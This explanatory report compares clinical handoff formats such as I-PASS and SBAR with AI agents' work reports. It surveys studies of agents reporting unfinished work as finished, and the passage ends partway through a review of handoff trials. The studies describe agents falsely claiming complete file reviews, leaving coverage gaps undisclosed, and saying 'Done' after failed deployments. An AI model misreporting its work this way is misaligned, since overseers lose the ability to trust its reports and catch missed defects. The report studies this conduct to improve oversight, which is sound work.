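# What Research on Clinical Handoffs Suggests for How AI Agents Should Report Task Status

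## Clinical handoffs and agents' work reports: the background

A clinical handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician to another. British hospitals call it a handover, and American doctors often call it a sign-out. Over the past two decades, many hospitals have adopted fixed formats for handoffs because improvised ones easily leave out something the next clinician needs. A similar transfer now happens with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a file reader, a command line or a browser. An agent usually ends its work with a written report, which the person who set the task relies on to decide whether to accept the result. Since agents often present unfinished work as finished, the hospital formats are an obvious place to look for a better kind of report. But a format could make reports more complete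 without helping the reader catch false claims.

### What a handoff is and why hospitals standardized it

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the US federal agency for research on patient safety, gives a fuller definition in its nursing handbook, *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008). In a handoff, one provider passes information, authority and responsibility to the next, who has an opportunity to ask questions and confirm. The night doctor therefore takes on responsibility for the patient as well as receiving an update.

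Handoffs within a unit happen at every shift change, whether or not anything about the patient has changed. Handoffs between units happen because the patient's condition has changed, for example when someone leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the evidence on structured handoffs, notes that transfers between units also bring in an entirely new team. Some nursing units transfer or discharge 40 to 70 percent of their patients in a single day, according to the 2008 handbook.

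*Signout Fallout* (Starmer and Landrigan, 2018) discusses a handoff that failed because it left out one detail. A 43-year-old woman was in intensive care with bleeding around a mass in her brain. Her doctors agreed to start a low dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, if that day's brain scan showed no change. The senior resident (a doctor in specialty training) told the intern to start heparin if the scan was unchanged, but didn't give a dose. The intern passed the same instruction to the resident on call that night. He checked the scan, saw in the records that the patient had a history of irregular heartbeat, concluded that the day team must have wanted the full treatment dose, and ordered it. The bleeding grew and the patient died. Nobody had said anything untrue, but the on-call resident filled in the missing dose with his own assumption. Starmer and Landrigan argue that a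 stated dose, or a question from the on-call resident, could have prevented the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has linked communication failures to 30 percent of malpractice claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. Those figures cover all kinds of communication, and a bad handoff is usually one failure among several, so nobody has a good estimate of the harm that handoffs cause by themselves, as AHRQ acknowledges. Still, the pressure to act was growing, because limits on residents' working hours meant more shift changes and training had not kept up. Harvard Medical School's account of how I-PASS began describes residents who learned strict formats for taking histories and presenting cases on daily rounds, but had almost no such structure for handoffs at the end of a shift.

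In 2006 the Joint Commission made a standardized approach to handoffs one of its national safety goals. In 2011 the council that accredits US residency programs began requiring formal training in handoffs, according to PSNet's *Written Signout*. The Joint Commission's current rule, in *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires hospitals to have a handoff process that gives the two sides an opportunity for discussion, but it prescribes no particular format.

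### SBAR and I-PASS

SBAR is the shorter of the two best-known formats, and it suits one message about one problem. The letters stand for situation (what is happening now), background (the relevant history), assessment (what the speaker thinks the problem is) and recommendation (what the speaker wants done). Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff* traces the checklist to patient-safety leaders at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system.

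The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) gives a sample phone call about a patient who is in intense pain. The caller says that the patient had a hip operation two days ago and now has a fever and a red, draining incision. The caller adds that the patient may be developing an infection, and that the doctor should come and see him and might want blood tests. NHS England's *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017) describes SBAR as a way of communicating information that requires a response, a description that fits the phone call well.

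I-PASS, which Starmer and her colleagues developed in 2011, covers a whole transfer of care. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* sets out its five parts. The sender first gives the illness severity in one word, either "stable", "unstable" or "watcher", which means the patient's course is uncertain. The patient summary covers the events that led to admission, the treatment so far and the plan. The action list gives the remaining tasks, with times and owners. Situation awareness and contingency plans cover what might happen and how to respond. The last part is synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming clinician restates the main points and asks questions so that the sender can correct any misunderstanding.

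A training document, NCQC PSO's *Handoff Communication Case Example* (2015), applies both formats to one patient. Shortened and in plainer words, the I-PASS version runs as follows:

- Illness severity: watcher.
- Patient summary: a 93-year-old man with advanced lung cancer, in hospice care, who came in this morning with fever and breathlessness. The working diagnosis is pneumonia with sepsis. He has received antibiotics and two liters of fluid, and his blood pressure is holding.
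- Action list: check his urine output at 1 am, because it has been low. Finish the medication history, which the emergency department started. Ask the physician about prevention of blood clots, which the admission orders do not address.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: if his breathing gets worse, call the physician, who may want more oxygen or a breathing mask. If his blood pressure falls, remember that the family does not want aggressive treatment in intensive care, or a breathing tube.
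- Synthesis by receiver: blank on the page, because the incoming clinician supplies it.

The SBAR version of the same handoff includes the urine check but omits the unfinished medication history and the question about blood clots. The writer could have put both under "recommendation", so one training sheet is weak evidence about the formats. But SBAR has no heading reserved for unfinished work, and a writer can fill in all four headings without noticing that something is missing.

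Without a set format, doctors tend to summarize the patient's case and leave out plans for what might go wrong. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, asked 30 hospital doctors in Geneva, 28 of them with no handoff training, to hand off simulated patients to a colleague. The doctors opened 97 percent of these handoffs with the patient summary, and 54 percent contained no contingency plan. When the same doctors received handoffs, only one restated what she had heard, and only for one patient. Some of the cases probably didn't need a contingency plan, since the senior doctors who wrote the model answers gave none for three of the eight.

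The one-word severity label also has limits. *I-PASS Illness Severity Identifies Patients at Risk for Overnight Clinical Deterioration* covers 28,235 written handoffs. Residents had marked about a fifth of them as "watcher" or as belonging to the sickest group, and that fifth accounted for 41 percent of the 98 overnight emergency calls in the analysis. The label helped identify patients at risk, but more than half of the calls were for patients with neither label.

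I-PASS is also the name of a program that includes a workshop, role-play, observation by senior staff and a campaign to keep the habit going. Starmer and Landrigan report that preventable adverse events (harm to patients from errors in care) fell by 30 percent at nine hospitals. That result is for the whole program, and the five headings are one part of it.

### Agents, transcripts and work reports

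An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test. It receives the output, chooses the next step, and continues until it writes a final message. The transcript records the tool calls, their outputs and the agent's messages in order.

Some agents also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job, and the software may store the subagents' steps separately from their own. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on file reviews and had to merge these records to tell which files an agent and its subagents had opened.

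A work report is an agent's own account of what it did, found and left undone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a report as a collection of checkable claims. In one part of the study, 409 reports from real programming sessions contained 2,356 claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the records, or nearly six per report. A report can therefore be mostly accurate but wrong about something important.

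The overseer is the person who gave the agent the task and decides whether to accept the result. Overseers could read the transcript instead of the report, but Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action. They hand over a task, do something else and come back to a report. In "vibe coding", where people describe what they want in ordinary language and barely review the code, the report may be the main basis for accepting the work. An agent that resumes the job in a new session also depends on the records the earlier session left.

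### False completion claims, undisclosed gaps and plain failure

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to review 60 files and the agent opens 40. If the agent reports that it reviewed all 60, it makes a false completion claim, a statement that work is finished or was done when the transcript or the state of the system shows otherwise. If the agent lists some findings and never mentions the other 20 files, every sentence in the report may be true, but the report leaves an undisclosed gap, which is unfinished work that it neither mentions nor explicitly claims was done. If the agent lists the 20 files as unread, it has reported its incomplete review accurately.

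Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete reviews in this way, calling the categories explicit overclaim, omission and admission. They count overclaims and omissions as misleading, and together these made up most of the incomplete reviews in their tests. An omission can fairly count as misleading because their instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention the gap had left a direct request unanswered. Their method compares the report with the tool calls and doesn't judge intent, so an agent that lost track of what it skipped gets the same mark as one that concealed it.

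The accuracy of a report is separate from the quality of the work. An agent can find every defect in a set of files and still falsely claim to have read all of them. It can also fail and report the failure accurately. Yang and colleagues show how an agent might accurately report unfinished work. In their example, an agent tested a plugin for OpenCode against a stand-in for the program, then assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The rewritten report keeps the successful test, names the stand-in, and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." This doesn't fix the plugin, but the overseer now knows what to try next.

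Some reports fall between these extremes, and most of the work they describe was done. In another of their cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request (a proposal to change a code base) that the user wanted updated stayed as it was. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the old version and the new one had not started. A reader looking for signs of effort would have found plenty in both cases, despite the errors.

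Yang and colleagues' "unfaithful" category includes false completion claims as well as wrong explanations, wrong quantities, and claims that go beyond the evidence even when nothing contradicts them. Their figures and those of Smyth and colleagues measure different things.

### Matching the parts

I-PASS and an agent's work report line up roughly like this:

| Part of I-PASS | What it gives the receiving clinician | Counterpart in a work report |
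|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How worried to be about this patient | Completion status: whether the task is finished, partly finished or blocked |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the team has done | Account of the work done |
| Action list | Tasks that remain, with times and owners | Open items: parts that are unfinished, blocked, unchecked or waiting on someone else |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong and what to do then | Uncertainty: what the agent is unsure of, and what to do if it is wrong |
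| Synthesis by receiver | A chance to correct a misunderstanding | The overseer's confirmation of what the report means before accepting the work |

This comparison is provisional, and each row needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it. The action list probably fits best, because a medication history that someone started but did not finish is much like a feature that an agent wrote but did not test.

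Illness severity corresponds less closely to completion status. It describes the patient, who can be unstable even after excellent care, while completion status is the agent's assessment of its own work. Contingency plans and uncertainty overlap but differ, since a doctor can be sure of a diagnosis and still plan for the patient getting worse overnight. AHRQ's *Tool: Handoff* lists the degree of certainty about a patient and the contingencies as separate items.

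The table has no row for supporting evidence because I-PASS has no heading for proof that the sender did what the sender reports. Clinical handoffs may need that proof less than agents' reports do, because the night doctor has the chart and the patient down the hall and will be dealing with both until morning. An overseer who accepts an agent's work may never look at it again, so any evidence has to come with the report or from a check the overseer makes before accepting the work. Clinicians and agents also differ in what pushes them toward a false report, which a table of headings cannot show.

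The gap between completeness and truth matters most in the last row. In an example from AHRQ's 2008 handbook, a laboratory technician phones with a result for Mr. Green, the nurse asks whether it is for Mrs. White, and the technician corrects her. The nurse then reads back the right name and a potassium level of 5.1. The read-back works because the technician knows the right answer and the nurse has misheard it. If the technician had misread the potassium level, the nurse would have repeated the wrong number and the technician would have confirmed it. Similarly, if an agent wrongly reports "all 60 files reviewed" and an overseer reads that back, the agent could confirm it.

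## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

In published studies, the rate at which agents report unfinished work as finished ranges from 3 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted. The most detailed measurements come from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tests that Smyth and colleagues built. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 80.4 percent of those runs, its report misled the reader about the omission.

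### Five file reviews and twelve models

In each task, the agent reviews a folder and writes a one-page brief. Three folders hold code: a billing service that needs a security audit (100 files), the configuration of a company's servers and networks (100 files), and a payments service awaiting a release decision (221 files). The other two hold text. In one, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and in the other it plans a software team's next block of work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as a nightly backup that reports success although it has been failing for weeks.

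The researchers didn't break any tools, hide any files or press the agent to claim success. Every folder also fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each commercial model they tested. The largest folder fills 76 percent of the smallest window.

Eight of the twelve models were commercial models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and each ran in the command-line program that its customers use. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, for a total of 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 40 runs because it refused the three code reviews.

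The prompts asked each agent how it had scoped its review, which was much like giving it a coverage heading to fill in. Most agents with a gap to declare still denied it or avoided mentioning it. Adding a coverage line to a report template is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. It may help somewhat, but Smyth and colleagues did not run the tasks without the request, so their results can't show whether it does.

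Their rule for what counts as reading is generous. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file in the folder, then searched the outputs of the agent's tools for those lines. A file counts as "touched" if even one of those lines turns up, whether the agent opened the file, ran a search that returned the line, or left the reading to a subagent. Seeing only the file's name doesn't count.

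An agent can touch every file and still skip most of the text. Agents read every line that the researchers could trace in only 19.3 percent of runs. In 17.8 percent of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of those lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol touched every file and reported that it had read all 240 proofs, but it saw only 57 percent of the lines. Because a run like this still counts as complete, the 67.9 percent figure is a low estimate of how often agents skipped something.

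Runs that touched every file got their verdict automatically. For the other 774, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose among three verdicts.

| Verdict | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admission: the report discloses the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
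| Omission: the report leaves the gap undisclosed | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim: the report falsely claims a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents gave misleading reports, meaning omissions or explicit overclaims, in 622 runs, or 55 percent of the total. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91.1 percent of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, and those don't affect the combined figure. The repeat test shows that the judge is consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

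Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never received the text of 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better report in one of its proof reviews. It said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each subfolder, and called the 113 unread proofs in the largest one "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

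Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a false claim of completeness is not evidence that the review was nearly complete.

Every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made explicit false claims rather than omitting the gap. Grok-4.6 made such claims in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9 percent. Grok-4.6 would therefore rank as the most honest model if only false claims counted, but it ranks near the middle when omissions count too.

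### Missed defects

These reports can leave the overseer unaware of missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that did not disclose a gap missed 42.0 percent. Agents that admitted partial coverage missed the most, at 76.8 percent.

The mix of tasks probably explains much of that last figure, so it is not strong evidence against candor. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find. The gap between 58.2 and 32.4 percent may also partly reflect which tasks tended to end in which verdict, since these rates pool all five tasks.

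Agents that admitted partial coverage also misled their overseers less, however many defects they missed. In the proof review, Opus 5 found two of the three flawed proofs, but the overseer knew which proofs it had not read and could send it back to read them before signing anything. In a security audit, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 said it had read the full source code of the billing service when it had not opened 59 of the 100 files. It missed all four defects, including one that left customers' full card numbers in storage, and its report gave the overseer no reason to look again.

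Across all the runs, agents missed a planted defect 1,702 times. In 993 of those cases the report was misleading about coverage, and in 367 the agent disclosed a gap. The other 342 misses came from runs in which the agent had opened every file, so an accurate list of opened files would have given no warning. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their context, and 1.8 percent when some or all of it had not. Even when Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof by itself, some runs certified it after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change.

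### Requiring agents to delegate

Splitting the reading among several agents is an obvious remedy for unread files. Smyth and colleagues tried this with six of the models, using prompts that were identical except that 600 runs required the agent to use subagents and 600 forbade them.

Delegation improved the reviews. Agents that had to delegate touched 97.3 percent of the files on average, compared with 86.9 percent for agents working alone, and reported 69.6 percent of the planted defects, compared with 49.9 percent. They made explicit false claims of a complete review in 16.3 percent of runs, compared with 34.5 percent for agents working alone.

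Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation did not make the agents more honest, because the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were above 90 percent either way. Their conclusion fairly describes the incomplete reviews, but delegation also reduced the number of those reviews from 342 to 195. Of the 600 reports in each group, 276 were misleading when the agents worked alone and 183 when they delegated, so an overseer who receives all of the reports is better off with delegation.

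Reports that admitted a gap, though, fell from 66 to 12. One possible reason is that the lead agent has only its subagents' accounts of what they read. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on such accounts without verifying them. The experiment did not test this explanation, and some groups are very small. For example, Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete when it had to delegate.

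### Claims checked against the result

In a file review, researchers have to infer from the transcript how much work the agent did. A customer-service task is easier to check, because they can look in the database to see whether a refund was made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. After each conversation, software compares the final state of the system with the correct one.

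The agents failed 1,730 of these tasks. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. The agent claimed success in 35.6 percent of them, acknowledged the failure or handed the customer to a person in 43.5 percent, and was unclear in the rest. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. That model tended to reason about why the request should have worked without checking whether it had.

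These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the tasks that the agents completed. The agents made 616 false claims of success in 9,876 conversations, a rate of 6.2 percent.

The share of failures that agents falsely claimed as successes also varied by task, from 45 to 48 percent in airline and retail to only 3 percent in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, and Advani suggests that such an independent check may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only setting in the study with this feature and contributed just 15 false claims, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result, as Advani acknowledges.

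Advani identified claims of success by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and people who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them. But a phrase search doesn't show which action a message refers to. Suppose a customer wants to cancel two bookings, and the agent cancels one and accurately reports that it did so "successfully". The task has failed, so this agent would be counted with one that cancelled nothing but claimed success. The 35.6 percent therefore probably includes some incomplete reports along with the invented ones.

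A second benchmark in the same paper avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and some of them finish by writing either "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani left out runs with no status and agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they stopped. In 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had written "success". The rate was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2 percent) than on the hardest (70.1 percent), so false claims of success are not confined to long and tedious jobs. But the models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and they could not use the status field to report a task as partly done.

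### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang and colleagues studied how often false reports turn up in ordinary work, which benchmarks can't show. They drew a random sample of sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of programming sessions that developers had agreed to share, and took one work report from each. One researcher checked every claim in a report against the records of the session up to that point, and another verified the result. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

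Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. These reports cover both finished and unfinished work, so the figure is the closest of any here to what someone overseeing coding agents might see on a normal day. It isn't a direct measure of how often agents falsely claim completion. Wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations raise it, and it misses undisclosed gaps, because a report that never mentions a skipped part makes no claim about it that anyone could check.

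In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used an AI model to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, which produced 16,118 episodes. In 22.58 percent of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Typically, the agent said that a feature, an upload or a set of tests had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Two people checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

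The 22.58 percent is a share of developers' objections, not of sessions or reports. Tang and colleagues could not count a false report if the developer accepted it, or found the problem a week later and fixed it by hand, because the conversation would contain no objection. Their sample also overlaps with that of Yang and colleagues, since 5,785 of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent.

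Complaints outside programming logs have the same weakness. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. In 10.3 percent of these, the agent had given a false account of its actions. The researchers then showed 73 experienced users examples of each type of failure. How often people posted about a type was essentially unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. The users also judged the more severe types harder to notice. Complaints can establish that false reports happen in practice and annoy people, but the number of complaints is weak evidence of how often false reports happen.

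### Why the rates differ

The main figures answer different questions, as the second column of this table shows.

| Data | What the rate is a share of | Test of truth | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | File reviews that left at least one file unread | Files in the transcript, compared with the report by an AI judge | 80.4% misleading, including 52.8% with an explicit false claim |
| tau2-bench | Failed customer-service tasks | Final state of the system, and phrases in the closing message | 35.6% |
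| AppWorld | Failed errands for which the agent declared a status | Automatic tests of the apps' final state | 75.8% |
| SWE-chat sample | All sampled work reports | Researchers' comparison of each claim with the session's records | 37.24% |
| Coding sessions with pushback | Episodes in which a developer objected | What the developer and agent wrote, as labeled by an AI model | 22.58% |

For two of these benchmarks, the share of all runs that end in an explicit false claim can be calculated by multiplying the share that the agent leaves unfinished by the share of those in which it claims to have finished. The result is 35.9 percent for OverclaimBench (67.9 percent times 52.8 percent) and 6.2 percent for tau2-bench (17.5 percent times 35.6 percent). Agents left OverclaimBench's file reviews unfinished almost four times as often as they failed tau2-bench's customer-service tasks, but when they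 fell short, they were only about one and a half times as likely to claim success. Most of the gap between the two benchmarks therefore comes from how often agents fall short.

This also means that to judge the risk in a particular kind of work, an overseer needs to know both how often the agent finishes it and how often the agent reports unfinished work as finished. If an agent nearly always finishes a job, "done" will usually be true even if the agent never reports a failure. The same habit is much more dangerous on a job that the agent finishes a third of the time.

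The tests of truth also differ, and the same report can pass one and fail another. Suppose an agent changes the wrong flight and tells the customer that the flight has changed. Comparing the report with the transcript might not reveal the error, because the transcript shows a successful change, but checking the database would. If an agent touches all 221 files but overlooks a serious defect, OverclaimBench counts its claim of a complete review as accurate, although an overseer who relied on the review would miss the defect. Checking the transcript catches agents that misreport what they did. Checking the end state also catches agents that are sincerely wrong about what they achieved, but it can't distinguish between the two groups.

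### Demanding tasks and newer models

The OverclaimBench figures come from tasks designed to be hard. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested folders and scattered the evidence for some defects across several files, partly because smaller and simpler folders did not reliably produce false reports. Real code bases often look like this, but much of the work people give agents does not. The researchers warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. Running each task 20 times shows how much an agent's behavior varies on that task, but it doesn't make up for having only five tasks. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

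The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested. If they behave better when they suspect a test, the true rates could be higher than the measured ones. The prompts were written to sound like ordinary requests, so this effect may be small.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in OverclaimBench, and the evidence about the newer ones is less specific. Both companies now track the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the kinds of misbehavior seen in coding.

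OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its later model GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as the earlier Sol. That is encouraging, but the figure combines many kinds of misbehavior, so false reports could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This result doesn't show how often an agent overstates its coverage without such instructions.

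Tang and colleagues cover the longest period, from February 2025 to April 2026. Over that time, developers objected less often per message they sent, while inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of their objections. This doesn't show that false reports became more common, because objections as a whole became rarer. The rise in share is also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyze code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Some of the rise may reflect the growth of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reporting features in 26.66 percent of objections, compared with 20.36 percent in editors.

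Newer models will probably finish more of the jobs that the OverclaimBench agents left incomplete. That alone would reduce the number of misleading reports, as requiring delegation did. But agents might not be any more candid about the gaps in the jobs they still leave unfinished, and in the delegation experiment they were less candid.

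## What trials of structured handoffs found

When hospitals adopt a structured handoff program, clinicians pass on more of the information the format requires. It is much less clear whether these programs reduce harm to patients. In the best-known study, errors and preventable harm fell after nine hospitals adopted I-PASS, but the study had no comparison group. Two randomized trials of I-PASS found no significant benefit to patients, nor did randomized trials of two other formats.

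### How the studies work

Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies, which have no control group. They are inexpensive and can cover whole hospitals, but anything else that changed in the same months could explain the result. If a ward introduces a new format in January and makes fewer errors that spring than it did the previous autumn, the format may be the reason. But doctors who were new in the autumn have more experience by spring, and the hospital may have installed new prescribing software in between. Staff may also take more care because they know researchers are counting errors (the Hawthorne effect).

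A cluster randomized trial avoids most of these problems by randomly assigning whole wards or teams to the new method or the old one and following both groups over the same months. Researchers assign whole teams because doctors who learn a new format will use it with their colleagues, who may then pick it up. But a trial with a thousand patients may have only eight wards to assign, so one ward with unusually sick patients can distort the result.

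In a stepped-wedge trial, all units start with the old method and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. One unit might switch in October, another in November, and so on. Hospitals are easier to recruit because every unit gets the new method, and between the first switch and the last, researchers can compare units that have switched with units that haven't. But the data on the new method come mostly from later months, so researchers have to adjust for anything else that was changing over time. A poor adjustment can make it look as if the new method had an effect when it didn't, or hide a real effect.

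Clinicians nearly always know which handoff method they are using, whatever the trial's design. Researchers can hide the method from the people who judge whether an error occurred, but not all do.

### The nine-hospital study and its successors

I-PASS grew out of a before-and-after study on two children's wards. The program in that study used an earlier format called SIGNOUT?, moved handoffs to a quiet room and brought the whole team together for them. According to AHRQ, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions and preventable adverse events from 3.3 to 1.5. The developers then replaced SIGNOUT? with I-PASS, expanded the training and tried the program at nine hospitals.

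Starmer and her colleagues reported in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) that medical errors, including those that did no harm, fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions across 10,740 admissions of children. Preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, which is the 30 percent reduction that Starmer and Landrigan cite. This is one fewer preventable injury for about every 70 admissions. Doctors also covered more of the required information in about the same time as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

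Some details suggest the program was at least partly responsible for the fall in errors. The researchers searched for errors themselves, so the fall doesn't simply reflect staff reporting fewer of them. Unpreventable adverse events hardly changed, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after. If the children in the second period had been less sick, those events would probably have fallen too.

Still, the researchers did not randomize the hospitals or compare them with hospitals that lacked the program. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, and at one of those three they rose. Overall, there was no change in medication errors, procedural errors, falls or infections caught in the hospital. The medication result is disappointing because a better handoff should prevent some medication errors. For example, the patient who died after receiving too much heparin got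 the wrong dose because the handoff left the dose out.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023) describes how Starmer and her colleagues later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals. These included community hospitals and doctors who treat adults, so the study helps answer the objection that I-PASS might suit only children's wards at teaching hospitals. Reported adverse events related to handoffs fell by 47 percent. But this was another before-and-after study, and the residents who reported the events knew what the program was supposed to achieve. The figure deserves the same caution an overseer would apply to an agent's own count of its mistakes when judging a new report format.

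Smaller before-and-after studies mostly show that clinicians can learn a format and keep using it. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and complications did not differ significantly.

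*The design and application of an intensive care unit point-of-care nursing handover* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested an SBAR checklist. It reports that nurses missed fewer items and that "nursing risks" fell from 5 to 1.67 percent. Three cases in 60 and one case in 60 would give those percentages, so the reported fall in risks may rest on very few events. Researchers still use this design. For example, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared adherence to I-PASS before and after training at a hospital in Sudan.

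### Eighteen teams in Vancouver

A randomized trial also tested the SIGNOUT? format from the developers' first study, with a less encouraging result. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomized 18 medical teams at Vancouver General Hospital. Nine teams had a 45-minute training session, a pocket card, and a set time and quiet place for handoffs. They also learned a rule for choosing which patients to hand off, such as those newly admitted, dying or waiting for test results, because the day teams had too many patients to discuss them all. The other nine teams handed off patients as usual.

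The trained teams handed off 62.90 patients per 1,000 patient nights, compared with 46.86 for the other teams. But the error rates were similar, at 4.8 percent with the training (12 errors among 250 patients) and 4.1 percent without it (8 among 196). Twenty errors are too few to show whether the training changed the error rate. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about half the error rate with the training to nearly three times the rate.

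The way the researchers counted errors also made it hard to detect a benefit from the training. They checked charts only for patients the day team had handed off, so if a team never mentioned a patient and something went wrong overnight, that error wasn't counted. Handing off more patients may have been the training's main benefit, but the error rate couldn't reflect it. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the claims in an agent's report will miss gaps the report doesn't mention.

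Across all patients, there were 46 deaths in the trained group and 52 in the other, and 8 and 7 overnight transfers to intensive care. Neither difference was significant, but overnight doctors ordered more tests and treatments for the trained teams' patients. Tam and colleagues suggest this was because the trained teams' handoffs contained more instructions to follow up. If so, the handoffs changed what the receiving doctors did, but the trial can't show whether the extra tests and treatments helped.

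### The two randomized trials of I-PASS

*Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) describes a stepped-wedge trial in eight intensive care units. Clinicians said a poor handoff had left them inadequately prepared after 7.2 percent of handoffs with the new method, compared with 10.2 percent with the old one. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner, spend less time on a ventilator or need a breathing tube put back in less often.

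These outcomes are not very sensitive to handoff quality. How long a patient needs a ventilator depends mostly on the illness, so a better handoff could prevent several mistakes without shortening that time. The improvement in preparedness, on the other hand, may be overstated, because the clinicians rated their own readiness and knew which method they had used.

The other trial measured harm directly. In *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS to six children's intensive care units in Argentina in random order. The trial ran from July 2018 to May 2019, and each unit spent at least three months using its old method and at least four using the new one.

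The doctors adopted the format. After the change, the receiving doctor restated the main points in 87.6 percent of handoffs, up from 1.3 percent. The share of written handoffs that gave the illness severity rose from 0.7 to 94.5 percent. Doctors also spent longer on each patient, 7.29 minutes, up from 5.96.

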